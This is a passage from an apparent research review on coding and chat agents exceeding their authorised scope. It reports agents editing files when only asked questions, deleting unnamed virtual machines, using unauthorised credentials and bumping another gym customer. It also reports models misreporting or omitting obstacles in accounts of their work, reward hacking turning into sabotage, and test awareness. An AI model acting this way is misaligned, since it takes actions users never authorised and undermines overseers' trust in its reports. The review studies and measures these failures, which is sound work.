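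*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) focuses entirely on missing information. It studies "action-boundary violations", in which an agent given a harmless but incomplete instruction acts outside the limits of the task. It covers Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode on 69 families of tasks in DevOps (releasing software and keeping it running). A blog post of the same name (2026) about the benchmark gives the example of an agent told to restart "the failing service" when three services fit that description. The agent could ask which one the user meant, guess, or restart all three.

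According to the post, the benchmark has 2,208 versions of its prompts, and agents crossed at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of executed runs. These rates are far higher than Qu and colleagues', but the two tests measure different things. A wrong guess about which service to restart counts as a breach of scope even if the agent was trying to do exactly what the user asked. The rates may also exclude runs in which the agent stopped to ask, if those don't count as executed. These results are better evidence that agents guess when they should ask than that they pursue larger aims.

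### The same model in different products

Qu and colleagues ran about 7,500 tests across four products and six models. Three of the models ran in all four products, so readers can compare the effect of changing the product with that of changing the model.

| Product | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
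| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

Qu and colleagues classify OpenHands, an open-source product, as one that asks before continuing, and the other three products as more permissive. OpenHands had by far the lowest overeager rate with every model. It also completed the most tasks, so its low rate wasn't simply the result of doing less.

The experiment doesn't show whether permission prompts prevent overstepping, because Qu and colleagues switched them off in every product so that the tests could run without a person. OpenHands' low rate may come from its instructions, its tools or a tendency to stop and ask a question, and the study doesn't separate these. But with GLM-4.6, OpenHands deleted a folder containing a file marked "do not delete" without asking. A better test of permission prompts would run one product with the prompts on and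 off, and have a simulated user answer them.

The 27.7% for Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code also calls for some caution. In the full results, 8.8% of these runs set off a trap of the most serious kind, which would be 44 of 500 runs, but the results list only 14 such traps. The two figures would agree if there had been about 160 runs. The finding that products matter doesn't depend on this number, because OpenHands also had significantly lower rates than each of the other products with the other two models.

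### When the user only asks questions

A developer who asks "Why is this so slow?" may want an explanation, a fix or both. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tested whether agents find out what the developer wants before acting. They started with real sessions between developers and Claude Code. A language model picks a natural place to cut each session, and an auditor model, set up much as in Petri, plays the developer from there for up to three exchanges. A judge then reads the whole transcript but scores only what the agent does after the cut.

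One study used the same 100 sessions for three models and three tests, which gave 900 audits. Two of the tests examined how agents respond when they lack permission for something. Each model had the highest rate of overstepping on a different test.

In the third test, "only questions", the developer never asks for a change. Some questions are about method, such as "How do we deploy this application to production?" Others point to a weakness in the code, such as "Is there a better way to implement this feature?" The agent can answer at any length, include finished code in its reply, and read files or run tests to investigate. It fails if it edits a file or changes anything else without permission.

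Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, failed in 31 of 100 audits. DeepSeek V4 Pro failed in 15 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. All three had a system prompt with the instruction to make "the smallest change that correctly accomplishes the user's request", which means making no change when the request is a question.

In Kimi's highest-scoring case, the developer asked why the agent had let a failure pass silently, and whether a different step would create a duplicate task. Kimi agreed with both criticisms and wrote "Let me fix both files", but then edited three files, making an additional change that the developer had not requested. When a developer asked DeepSeek how feasible something would be, it replied that it was fully feasible and that it had already implemented it.

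Kimi's reasoning in another audit hints at the cause. The developer had asked whether there was a better way to keep software builds separate. Kimi noted that this was a question "but it might be inviting a solution", reasoned about the design at length and then edited the file. It could have asked the developer to resolve the ambiguity it had noticed. This looks more like a bad guess about what it was authorised to do than an attempt to pursue its own aim, and it fits the definition of overeagerness well.

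The guess is sometimes reasonable. Lim and Neo chose sessions in which the agent had written all of the code, and a developer who leaves every edit to the agent may ask "Why is this slow?" hoping that it will speed things up. The judge accounts for permission given earlier in the session, so an agent may continue an approved plan while answering a question. But the judge does not consider what the developer probably wanted. The 31% therefore measures how often the agent acted without permission, and may include actions that developers welcomed.

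#### The dispute over small edits

To check the judge, a person reviewed ten of the 300 "only questions" audits without seeing its verdicts. The person and the judge agreed on seven, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.44. In the other two tests, the person and the judges agreed on every case they could decide. In all three disputed cases, only the judge counted the agent's edits as a failure. The agent had edited comments, a Markdown text file or a context document, but no working code.

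Lim and Neo side with the judge. Their rubric forbids editing any file while answering a question, so they think the human annotator misread the rubric. The judge did apply the rule correctly, but the rule itself is open to question. The rubric's standard is close to the literal request, while the annotator seems to have asked whether a reasonable user would mind the edit.

The choice of standard could greatly change the results. After weighting the sample to represent all the audits, Lim and Neo estimate that the person would agree with 55% of the judge's positive verdicts. That would leave about 29 of the 52 failures across the three models. This figure is very rough because it is based on only ten reviewed cases, and it doesn't show whether Kimi would still fail twice as often as DeepSeek. Reporting edits to working code separately from edits to comments and documents would let readers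 apply either standard.

#### Low averages and realistic conversations

A second judge scored how far each agent went beyond its mandate, from 1 for staying within it to 10 for abandoning it. The averages over all three tests were low, at 1.53 for Kimi, 1.50 for DeepSeek and 1.38 for GPT-5.6 Terra, and about seven in ten audits scored 1. These averages suggest that agents usually behaved well, but they obscure differences between them. Kimi and DeepSeek had nearly equal averages, although Kimi made unrequested changes twice as often as DeepSeek when the user only asked questions.

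The conversations seem to have been realistic. Lim and Neo had a judge compare transcripts with other real sessions and choose the more realistic one. The judge chose the audits in 42% of their comparisons, the real sessions they were based on in 43%, and scenarios that the auditor built from scratch in only 29%. The first two figures come from just ten sessions, however, and DeepSeek's "only questions" audits seemed slightly less realistic than their originals.

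The models also showed little sign of recognising the test. None said outright in any of the 900 audits that it was being tested, though a model can suspect a test without saying so. In five audits, a model seemed unsure whether it was being tested, but none of these were "only questions" audits. A model also seemed unsure in one of the 100 real sessions.

Two other features of the design could affect the ranking of the models. A DeepSeek model served as both auditor and judge, which may have biased DeepSeek's own results. Each model was also continuing work it hadn't done, because Claude had written the agent's side of every session up to the cut. Menon and colleagues found that some agents continued to drift after taking over from a weaker agent. Lim and Neo reduced that risk by removing sessions with known misbehaviour before testing. Each model had only one attempt per session, so the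 results can't show whether the same question would lead it to edit files every time.

#### Editing code that needs no edit

*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* found a similar readiness to edit when the user did ask for a fix but the code no longer needed one. It tested agents on 200 tasks based on out-of-date bug reports. The right response was to leave the code alone, but five recent models proposed unwanted changes in 35% to 65% of cases, not counting changes to tests and documentation. The paper calls this an "action bias".

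Telling the agents to reproduce the problem before fixing it helped somewhat. But when a bug was only partly fixed, agents with this instruction sometimes left it alone. A test for excessive action should therefore include some tasks that need action, so that an agent can't get a perfect score by doing nothing.

### What developers objected to

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for complaints in 20,574 real coding sessions from 1,639 projects, because simulated developers can't show whether real ones mind what an agent does. It counts an episode as a breach only if the developer corrects the agent or objects in the conversation, so nobody has to guess what a reasonable user would have wanted.

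GPT-5.4 read the sessions and listed possible episodes, then reviewed its list and removed 46% of them. A common mistake on the first pass was flagging behaviour as inappropriate when the developer had expressed no dissatisfaction. A judge looking for unrequested plans in chat could easily make the same mistake. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining 16,118 episodes and accepted 93% of that sample.

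"Self-initiated overreach", which means taking actions beyond the stated scope, occurred in 10.2% of the episodes. That is about 1,640 cases, or eight for every 100 sessions. Mainly, the agent either treated a narrow task as permission for a larger one, for instance by adding infrastructure that nobody had asked for, or changed the code when the user had only asked a question or requested an explanation. Lim and Neo set out to provoke this behaviour, so at least some real developers object to what they tested.

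Agents broke an explicit constraint in 38.3% of episodes, but this figure shouldn't be added to the first to get a total for excess, because an episode could have more than one label and not every broken constraint was a case of excess. One developer asked for a minimal database change and got a full migration workflow, which is clearly excessive. But the category also includes agents that showed too little initiative by continuing to ask for confirmation after the developer had told them to stop.

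Counting complaints misses some overreach, because a developer who likes the extra work or quietly undoes it leaves no objection in the log. Tang and colleagues expect overreach to draw complaints more reliably than small coding errors do. But they found that developers fixed the problem themselves more often after overreach than after any other kind of problem, probably because clicking "undo" is easier than explaining what to reverse, and some presumably click it without complaining.

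Across all types of problem, the developer lost only effort or trust in 90.5% of episodes. Only 11 episodes caused harm that was hard to reverse, and most of those involved an agent crossing an explicit limit on what it was authorised to do. Between February 2025 and April 2026, developers complained of fewer episodes per message, and overreach made up a smaller share of them. Better models may explain both declines, but the mix of products and tasks also changed.

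### From coding agents to chat

In both the "only questions" failures and the email example, the assistant takes a limited request as a sign that the user wants something larger, and delivers it without checking. A model that readily does this with code might well do it with emails, and Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot, has reported excessive proactiveness in that model. It would be reasonable to test such a model's chat behaviour first.

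But a good score on these tests is very weak evidence about behaviour in chat, because the scoring deliberately ignores text. Qu and colleagues count only changes and sensitive reads, and Lim and Neo's rubrics explicitly allow suggestions that the agent doesn't carry out. An assistant could attach a nine-step plan to every answer and still get a perfect score. Even for actions, Qu and colleagues' benchmark mostly catches security and privacy breaches. The 25 scenarios they label "scope creep" seem closest to the outreach plan, and in a repeat of the benchmark, only Codex CLI overstepped in any of them, doing so in 9.3% of its runs.

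Training incentives also differ between coding agents and chat assistants. A coding agent can often check its work by running tests, and Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward correct code and finished tasks more than respect for a developer's constraints. Chat replies can seldom be tested this way, so a chat assistant's overstepping is more likely to come from raters' preference for thorough answers.

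It is unclear whether models should show more excess in chat or as agents. A model might be more careful with tools because its actions have consequences, or it might use them to finish work that it would only have suggested in chat. None of these studies compares the same model's rates in both settings. We shouldn't assume that the rates would match, because even within coding, Sonnet 4.6's rate went from 1.1% in OpenHands to 27.7% in Claude Code in the product comparison.

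Lim and Neo's method could provide the missing comparison. A tester could continue the same 100 sessions with and without tools, and count unrequested changes, plans and offers in both. In an equivalent test for everyday chat, the user would paste in the client email and ask, "Why does this sound so stiff?" The judge would record whether the assistant explained the problem, rewrote the email unasked or went on to plan a campaign. The tester could then give the assistant access to the draft itself and check whether it still only suggested the new version or saved it over the old one.

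## What developers report about their own models

Developers can find behaviour that tests miss by searching the private logs of their own staff and customers, whereas outside researchers have only public or invented sessions. Developers publish some of their findings in launch posts and in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. According to *Section 4a*, hugobowne's third-party digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested the model's alignment for 24 hours before letting staff use it in agentic tools. The most concerning behaviour emerged only later, while staff were using the model under monitoring. Staff most often commented that the final version kept attempting tasks despite obstacles that called for human help.

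Developers decide what to publish about their own models, and outsiders can't check it against the logs. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, has an appendix on how the company monitors internal use, but Anthropic redacts parts of the report. Companies also differ in how hard they look for faults. The blogger thezvi complains in *GPT-5.6*, a review of one OpenAI card, that the card covers alignment less fully than Anthropic's cards usually do. A more thorough search will probably find more faults, so a longer list doesn't necessarily mean a worse model.

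Companies have a reason to play down faults, but John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Anadolu that they also have an interest in hyping what their systems can do. The security expert Bruce Schneier replied that similar behaviour has since turned up in outside evaluations. Thickstun's suspicion applies more to reports of dramatic incidents than to routine warnings to customers about unreliable behaviour. Those warnings are fairly believable because they could reduce sales. A company's assurances that the behaviour is rare deserve less trust when it gives no figures.

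### Overstepping during long tasks

Moonshot AI's launch post *Kimi K3* (2026) lists "excessive proactiveness" as a limitation of the model. When Kimi K3 encounters a minor problem or an ambiguous request in the middle of a task, it may make "unexpected decisions on the user's behalf". Moonshot attributes this to its emphasis in training on difficult, long-horizon (many-step) tasks. It doesn't report how often this happens, how many tasks it examined, or how it discovered the problem.

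Moonshot AI advises customers who need firm boundaries to write explicit constraints into the system prompt or into AGENTS.md, a file of instructions for coding agents. That may not be enough, since Lim and Neo found that Kimi K3 still bypassed file protections after a project file explicitly prohibited doing so, while the other two models they tested stopped. But Moonshot warns that Kimi K3's output can become highly unstable if it takes over a session from another model. Kimi K3 took over sessions this way in Lim and Neo's audits, so the switch may have caused some of the overstepping they found.

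OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes its methods in much more detail. OpenAI took the opening parts of real internal coding sessions and had both GPT-5.5 and the new flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, continue each one, with another model simulating the tools. A monitor then read each tested model's reasoning and graded its new turn for misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to. An unwanted outreach plan would probably not reach that level.

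OpenAI plots the level 3 results but gives no figures in the text. It reports only that GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions more often than GPT-5.5, that absolute rates were low, and that monitoring of real internal use showed increases of similar size. In one case, a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers). It couldn't find machines with those names, so it picked three others without asking and ran a destructive clean-up on them. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be lost. In another case, a user asked it to keep a job running, and it used login credentials that the user hadn't authorised.

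OpenAI attributes this to overeagerness and to reading instructions too permissively, so that the model assumes an action is allowed unless it is clearly prohibited. The virtual machine case fits this explanation well, because the user had named the machines to delete but hadn't ruled out deleting others. OpenAI doesn't say how it chose its examples, so they can't show which kind of overstepping is most common. OpenAI also cautions that internal coding work differs from outside use.

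After the release, The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files in "a handful" of cases when running with full access to a computer. OpenAI called this an honest mistake, in which the model mishandled a setting for a temporary folder and wiped the user's entire home directory. If so, the model made an error in carrying out a task rather than trying to do more than the user had asked, and the deletions should be counted as harm but not as excessive goal-directedness.

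In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, Anthropic says Mythos 5 sometimes takes "reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals". Its analysis of the model's internals indicates that the model recognises these actions as transgressive while taking them. If so, this fault differs from misreading an ambiguous request, and clearer instructions might do less to correct it. After security incidents involving its models, Anthropic identified recklessness in the narrow pursuit of a task as a recurring problem. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised its assessment of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

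### Newer models and the shelved release

Developers have published rates for some newer models, and these have mostly fallen. The first row below comes from hugobowne's *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, another part of the digest of Anthropic's card; the second from Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026); and the third from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for that model.

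| Behaviour tested | Share of cases, oldest model first |
|---|---|
| Destructive actions in production systems | Claude Opus 4.5: 25.0%; Opus 4.6: 8.2%; Mythos Preview: 0.8% |
| Going outside set limits (more than 1,800 scenarios) | Mythos 5: 39%; Mythos 5.1: 21%; Mythos 5.2: 3.1% |
| Going beyond the authorised target on a hard or impossible task | GPT-5.6 Sol: 48%; GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

None of these figures measures how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary work. Most scenarios in the second row could only be solved by going outside the limits, so they put far more pressure on a model than a typical request would. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 and its sister model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. Some of the fall from 39% to 3.1% could therefore come from models recognising the test. Anthropic says such suspicion makes real-world behaviour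 harder to predict.

The 0% for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret without the number of cases. A true rate of up to about 3% would still be plausible if OpenAI ran 100 cases, or up to about 0.3% if it ran 1,000. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol ran without its production safeguards, so the comparison is fair only if Astra did too. OpenAI has other evidence, including a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and concludes in its safety overview that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope.

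The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse. On September 28, 2026, less than four weeks after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI said it had shelved the new model, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and that in some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and authorisation, or on telling users what work it had done.

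Jain also said that GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on "model laziness", which NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* says includes a tendency to give up when a task became hard. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* presents the decision as a choice between a more persistent model and one that stays within its authority. All three articles draw on the same Wall Street Journal report, so they count as one source. Jain's on-the-record explanation is good evidence of why OpenAI held the model back, but it doesn't show how often the model overstepped, and none of the articles gives a rate.

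OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates it and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those involving agents. But both were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI seems to have made more progress on scope than on reporting, the other fault Jain had named. Leaving out obstacles also makes overstepping harder to catch, because an obstacle is often where the model should have stopped to ask.

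### The gym booking

In the best-known everyday case, an Australian man called Andrew asked Claude, which he was using through the agent software OpenClaw, to book him a gym class. TechRadar's *I thought asking an AI agent to book a gym class*, which relies on a report by the Australian broadcaster ABC, says Claude exploited a flaw in the gym's software to book further ahead than the gym normally allowed. Andrew then asked whether it could move him up the waitlist, and it did so by removing another customer. When he asked it to put that person back, it said it couldn't.

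Anadolu describes what seems to be the same incident, but doesn't mention that Andrew asked to move up the list. In its version, the assistant went beyond making a reservation and cancelled another customer's booking to improve his place. The assistant overstepped further if Andrew never asked to move up, because it then chose the goal as well as the method. If he did ask, only the method went beyond what he had authorised, since few people would expect a stranger to lose their place.

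Both articles about the case are second-hand, and neither cites logs or confirmation from the gym or Anthropic. OpenClaw's instructions and tools may also have contributed to the assistant's behaviour, so the case is weak evidence about Claude. It is still a plausible example of overeagerness, because the assistant was apparently trying to get Andrew what he wanted.

In another consumer case, reported by Mint, Meta's Muse agent accepted a $600 offer for a reviewer's keyboard and gave the buyer his pickup address. The reviewer later realised that he had set the permission to "Always", though he had thought Muse would still ask him about offers. That setting seems to have authorised the sale, so Muse probably didn't overstep, and the main fault was Meta's unclear explanation. Meta said it would make the prompt clearer.

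### What developers measure in ordinary chat

OpenAI also simulated the release of GPT-5.6 Sol in ordinary chat. It took ChatGPT conversations from users who allow it to use their data, had the new model rewrite the final reply, and looked for misaligned behaviour. The simulation predicted that the new model would conceal uncertainty 10% less often than GPT-5.5 and misrepresent whether work was complete about 30% less often. OpenAI also looked for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none.

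Neither result measures unrequested plans or conversational steering, and OpenAI's discussion of the simulation doesn't mention either behaviour. The search for new kinds of misbehaviour is weak evidence that these two behaviours were absent, because a reviewer might not consider a helpful-looking plan misaligned. The two reductions are also uncertain. OpenAI used a significance threshold of 0.1 without correcting for multiple comparisons, so if it tested ten behaviours that hadn't changed, about one would appear to have changed by chance.

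The same card includes simulated conversations about emotional reliance and a correction for the length of answers about health. On HealthBench Professional, a test of answers for clinicians, OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Adding a 1,000-character plan to an answer already over that length would lower the score by about three points. The penalty would be the same if the user had asked for the plan, so it measures verbosity without showing whether the assistant did more than the user wanted.

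Later cards don't seem to fill the gap. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has headings for obeying restrictions, deceiving users and behaviour in realistic work environments, but none for steering or unrequested plans. The alignment chapter has a heading for simulated internal coding traffic but none for simulated ChatGPT traffic. In its summary of the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic says its standard safety evaluations cover its usage policy, user wellbeing, and bias and integrity. An outreach plan attached to an email doesn't clearly fit any of these categories.

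Developers may well measure these behaviours privately. OpenAI's March 2026 change to teaser-style phrasing shows that it pays some attention to them. OpenAI could adapt its chat simulation by selecting conversations in which a real user had just declined an offer, then counting how often the new model's reply raised the offer again. The refusals would come from real users, but the offers they declined would come from the older model.

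### Does long-horizon training cause overstepping?

Moonshot AI gives no experiment to support its explanation for Kimi K3 and doesn't say why long tasks would cause the problem. One plausible mechanism is that training often rewards the model on a long task only when it finishes. If nobody is available to answer questions during training, a model that guesses and continues will get more reward than one that stops to ask. It may then keep guessing even when there is a user it could ask.

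OpenAI's experience gives this some support. OpenAI suspects that overstepping increased partly because GPT-5.6 Sol was more persistent at the highest reasoning efforts, when the model thinks longest. It also found that the effects could be stronger when the system prompt emphasised persistence. In another example, GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less easily but was worse at staying within scope. However, reasoning effort and system prompts are set when someone uses the model, so their effects suggest that persistence contributes to overstepping, but not that training on long tasks produced the persistence.

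Other changes could explain the same results. OpenAI used cautious prompts to stop earlier models from overwriting users' data, but it trained GPT-5.6 to avoid this without such prompts while improving its autonomy. The card also includes a test in which asking for unnecessary confirmation counts as a fault. OpenAI doesn't say it trained the model on this test, but rewarding a model for asking less could make it overstep more, even if all its training tasks were short.

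Longer tasks also give a model more chances to overstep, just as longer conversations gave ChatGPT more chances to make a suggestion that the user followed. The rate of overstepping per task can therefore rise even if the model is as cautious as before. OpenAI partly avoids this problem by starting both models from the same points and grading only one turn. But a turn can contain many actions, and a more persistent model may take more of them.

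The falling rates in the table suggest that models can get better at long tasks without overstepping more. Anthropic designed Claude Mythos 5.2 for "the most daunting technical challenges" (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026), yet it overstepped much less often than Mythos 5. Training on long tasks may still encourage overstepping, with other training counteracting it.

To test the explanation, a developer could train four copies of one model on the same kinds of work for the same total amount of training. Two copies would get short tasks and two would get long ones. In each pair, one copy could ask a simulated user questions without losing reward, and the other would have nobody to ask. If task length causes the overstepping, both copies trained on long tasks should overstep more than those trained on short ones. If having nobody to ask causes it, the copies that couldn't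 ask should overstep more at either task length.

All four copies would then need to attempt the same new tasks with the same system prompt and reasoning effort, and the developer should report oversteps per action as well as per task. The developer should also ask each copy to shorten an email without access to tools, because Moonshot's and OpenAI's explanations are about agents, not chat.

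## Fine-tuning experiments: does a trait learned in chat appear in other settings

A company may shape a model's character in chat and then sell the same model as an agent, so it matters whether habits learned in chat carry over to agentic tasks. The most direct experiment would train a chat model to be goal-directed, ambitious or persistent, and then test it in both settings. We found no published experiment of this kind. Some researchers have trained related traits but tested them only in written answers, and others have tested agents after training unrelated traits. The evidence about excessive goal-directedness is therefore indirect.

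### Training ambition and initiative

*Probing Power-Seeking in LLMs*, a write-up by an independent researcher, comes closest to testing this. The researcher fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on 6,000 examples of a Machiavellian character handling situations at work, after filtering out those with openly malicious intent. The model then answered 50 to 100 prompts in each of five areas, including running an online gaming guild, sharing out scarce resources and facing a possible shutdown. An LLM judge scored each answer from 1 to 100 for power-seeking and, separately, for overt misalignment.

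The original model scored low on both power-seeking and misalignment. After fine-tuning on office politics, it averaged 54.43 for power-seeking and 46.35 for misalignment, so the trait had spread well beyond office settings. The researcher concludes that the model sought power without much overt misalignment, but the eight-point gap between the averages is weak support for that.

Every test was a written prompt about planning, strategy or allocation, which gave an ambitious model ample opportunity to show its ambition. The results don't show whether the model would add an outreach plan when asked to shorten an email, or carry out such a plan if it had tools. Power-seeking is also a different trait from excessive goal-directedness. The nine-step plan goes far beyond the request but gives the assistant no control over anything.

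In *Persona Cartography*, Baines, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2026) trained a trait that sounds more relevant, Initiative. They found the trait by having Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, hold 2,500 conversations with simulated people and answer 72 forced-choice questions after each one. A statistical analysis of which answers went together produced four traits, and Initiative explained the most variation. They then trained two adapters, small sets of weight changes applied to the original model, one to raise Initiative and one to lower it. The first worked, while the second was weaker and less targeted. Both also lowered Epistemic Caution, another of the four traits.

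A trait found this way means only what its questions have in common, although the name "Initiative" suggests a readiness to volunteer things. A model could also answer a questionnaire as a proactive person would and still write a short email with nothing added. Baines and colleagues did not test the Initiative adapters in an agent, and they leave open whether their adapters would have the same effect under different system prompts.

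Giving a model a trait by prompting takes less work than fine-tuning, but the trait may not last long enough for a test of persistence. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) tested seven models in long dialogues and found that they gradually reverted from their prompted personas to their default behaviour. Similarly, when Baines and colleagues used a system prompt to make their model less open to experience, the effect faded over 15 turns, whereas an adapter's effect held steady.

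### From chat replies to an agent's emails

The best evidence on whether traits learned in chat carry over to agents comes from a small experiment published in May 2026. It used versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B that Maiya and colleagues had fine-tuned to have distinct personas, such as sarcastic, poetic or loving. For each base model, they had also trained a classifier to recognise the persona from a chat reply.

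The new experiment covered ten personas. For the chat test, each model answered 300 opening messages, with no system prompt describing its persona. For the agent test, each model received a long system prompt with a list of tools, then a task, and made tool calls with simulated results until it sent an email. The same classifier then predicted the persona from the email's body.

The results are macro-F1 scores. For each persona, F1 combines precision, the share of the classifier's "sarcastic" labels that are correct, with recall, the share of the sarcastic model's texts that it labels as sarcastic:

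$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If the sarcastic model wrote 300 emails and the classifier labelled 200 emails sarcastic, 120 of them correctly, precision would be 0.6, recall 0.4 and F1 0.48. Macro-F1 is the average F1 over all personas, each counted equally.

In chat, macro-F1 was 0.94 for Llama, 0.91 for Gemma and 0.86 for Qwen. In the agent's emails, it fell to between 0.29 and 0.55. Guessing would score about 0.09, and models without character training scored close to that, so the personas partly carried over from chat to email. The drop varied a good deal between personas.

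A reader objected that the model might be toning itself down because people expect work emails to be sober, not because of the agent setting. The author conceded that the experiment had not identified the cause, since the emails and the agent setting were both new to the model. The author then ran a version in which the system prompt had no agentic parts and the model only had to draft the email. The author concluded that most of the gap came from the agent setting and some from the email itself.

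That answer is reasonable, but "the agent setting" covers several things, including a long prompt, a strict output format and a series of tool calls, and any of them might weaken a persona. The lower score could also come from the classifier. It was trained to recognise sarcasm in chat replies, so it could miss sarcasm that takes a different form in an email, and the score would fall even if the model were just as sarcastic. Having human readers or an LLM judge score both sets of texts would help to test this.

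None of the ten personas is especially goal-directed, and the classifier assessed only wording. An agent whose emails no longer contain chatty offers could still be following up with ten firms through its tools. The experiment is a good reason not to assume that a trait measured in chat is equally strong in an agent, but it can't show whether excessive goal-directedness would be weaker or stronger there.

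### A habit that spread, and training that did not

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that spread beyond the setting where it was trained. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt called for playful language. While training this personality, OpenAI unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors about creatures. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 and rose further with GPT-5.4.

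Nerdy replies made up only 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. OpenAI compared training outputs on the same tasks with and without creature words, and found that the Nerdy reward scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. During training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it, although the reward applied only in the Nerdy condition.

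Goblin mentions rose by "nearly the same proportion" in other replies as in Nerdy ones, but they remained far more common in Nerdy replies. By OpenAI's figures, goblins appeared about 78 times as often in Nerdy replies as in others. If mentions doubled from 10 to 20 per hundred Nerdy replies, the same proportional rise elsewhere would be from about 0.13 to 0.26 per hundred.

Employees testing GPT-5.5 in Codex also noticed immediately that it often mentioned goblins, although the model never launched with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the mentions. This is the clearest case here of a chat habit appearing in an agent, though OpenAI doesn't report how often it happened. It is ambiguous evidence of generalisation because the habit may have been trained in again. OpenAI found many goblins in the example replies used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, and it points to a loop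 in which a model's outputs become data for later training.

Safety training seems to have generalised less well. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) studied models that had learned to exploit flaws in how their work was scored, known as reward hacking. According to *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the hacking persisted under prompts that explicitly prohibited it and developed into sabotage. Safety training on chat-style prompts reportedly improved the models' behaviour more in chat than in agentic tasks.

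One difference between the cases is that chat-style safety training had to displace a habit the model had learned from rewards on tasks, whereas nothing in an agent's work rewards avoiding goblins. If overeagerness in agents comes from similar rewards, a company could train its assistant to stop offering outreach plans in chat and find that the agent still carries them out.

### How the training prompt affects the spread

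Zhao and colleagues propose a more general explanation for why some habits spread. In their Persona Hierarchy Model, a language model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it adopts without special instructions, which influences its behaviour under every prompt. A system prompt can also evoke a local persona, such as a pirate or a stern critic. Training under a prompt that evokes a persona close to the default changes the default itself, so the new habit spreads to other prompts. When the evoked persona is more distant, training mostly changes that persona, and the habit stays confined to it.

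To test this, they measured how narrowly each habit spread:

$$\Delta = B(s_{\text{train}}) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} B(s)$$

Narrowness is the rate of a behaviour after training under the system prompt used in training, minus its rate under other test prompts, leaving out any that ask for the behaviour. Qwen3-4B, trained to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", did so in 56.0% of replies under that prompt and 39.4% under others. The narrowness was 16.6 percentage points, so the habit spread widely.

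They also measured how far each prompt moved the model from its default persona before any fine-tuning. They fed the model 10,000 web texts under each prompt, averaged its internal activations at the end of the input, and compared the average with that for the default prompt. Together, the two measurements test the theory's prediction that habits trained under more distant prompts will be narrower.

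Zhao and colleagues trained 120 models, one for each combination of 15 prompts, four habits and two starting models. The habits were mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, agreeing with wrong answers and reward hacking. The average correlation between distance and narrowness was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. Distance was therefore a useful predictor, but it left about half of the variation in narrowness unexplained for Qwen and about two-thirds for Llama. Zhao and colleagues say that distance can rank training prompts but can't forecast how far a particular habit will spread.

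The researchers also changed the distance to test whether it affects narrowness or only correlates with it. Before training a habit under a "Playful Mentor" prompt, they taught the model to answer web texts under that prompt as it would by default, which cut the distance from 0.0221 to 0.0014. The narrowness of reward hacking then fell from 18.5 points to −0.1, and that of sycophancy from 26.0 to 5.6. But the narrowness of the goblin habit fell only from 61.9 to 51.3, so the habit itself evidently matters as well as the prompt. Nobody has run this experiment on unrequested plans.

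Earlier training can have a similar effect. When models had first learned to mention goblins without a system prompt, the sycophancy they learned later spread more widely, and its narrowness fell from 20.7 to 7.4 points. Companies train their models in many stages, so the order of those stages could affect how widely a trait spreads.

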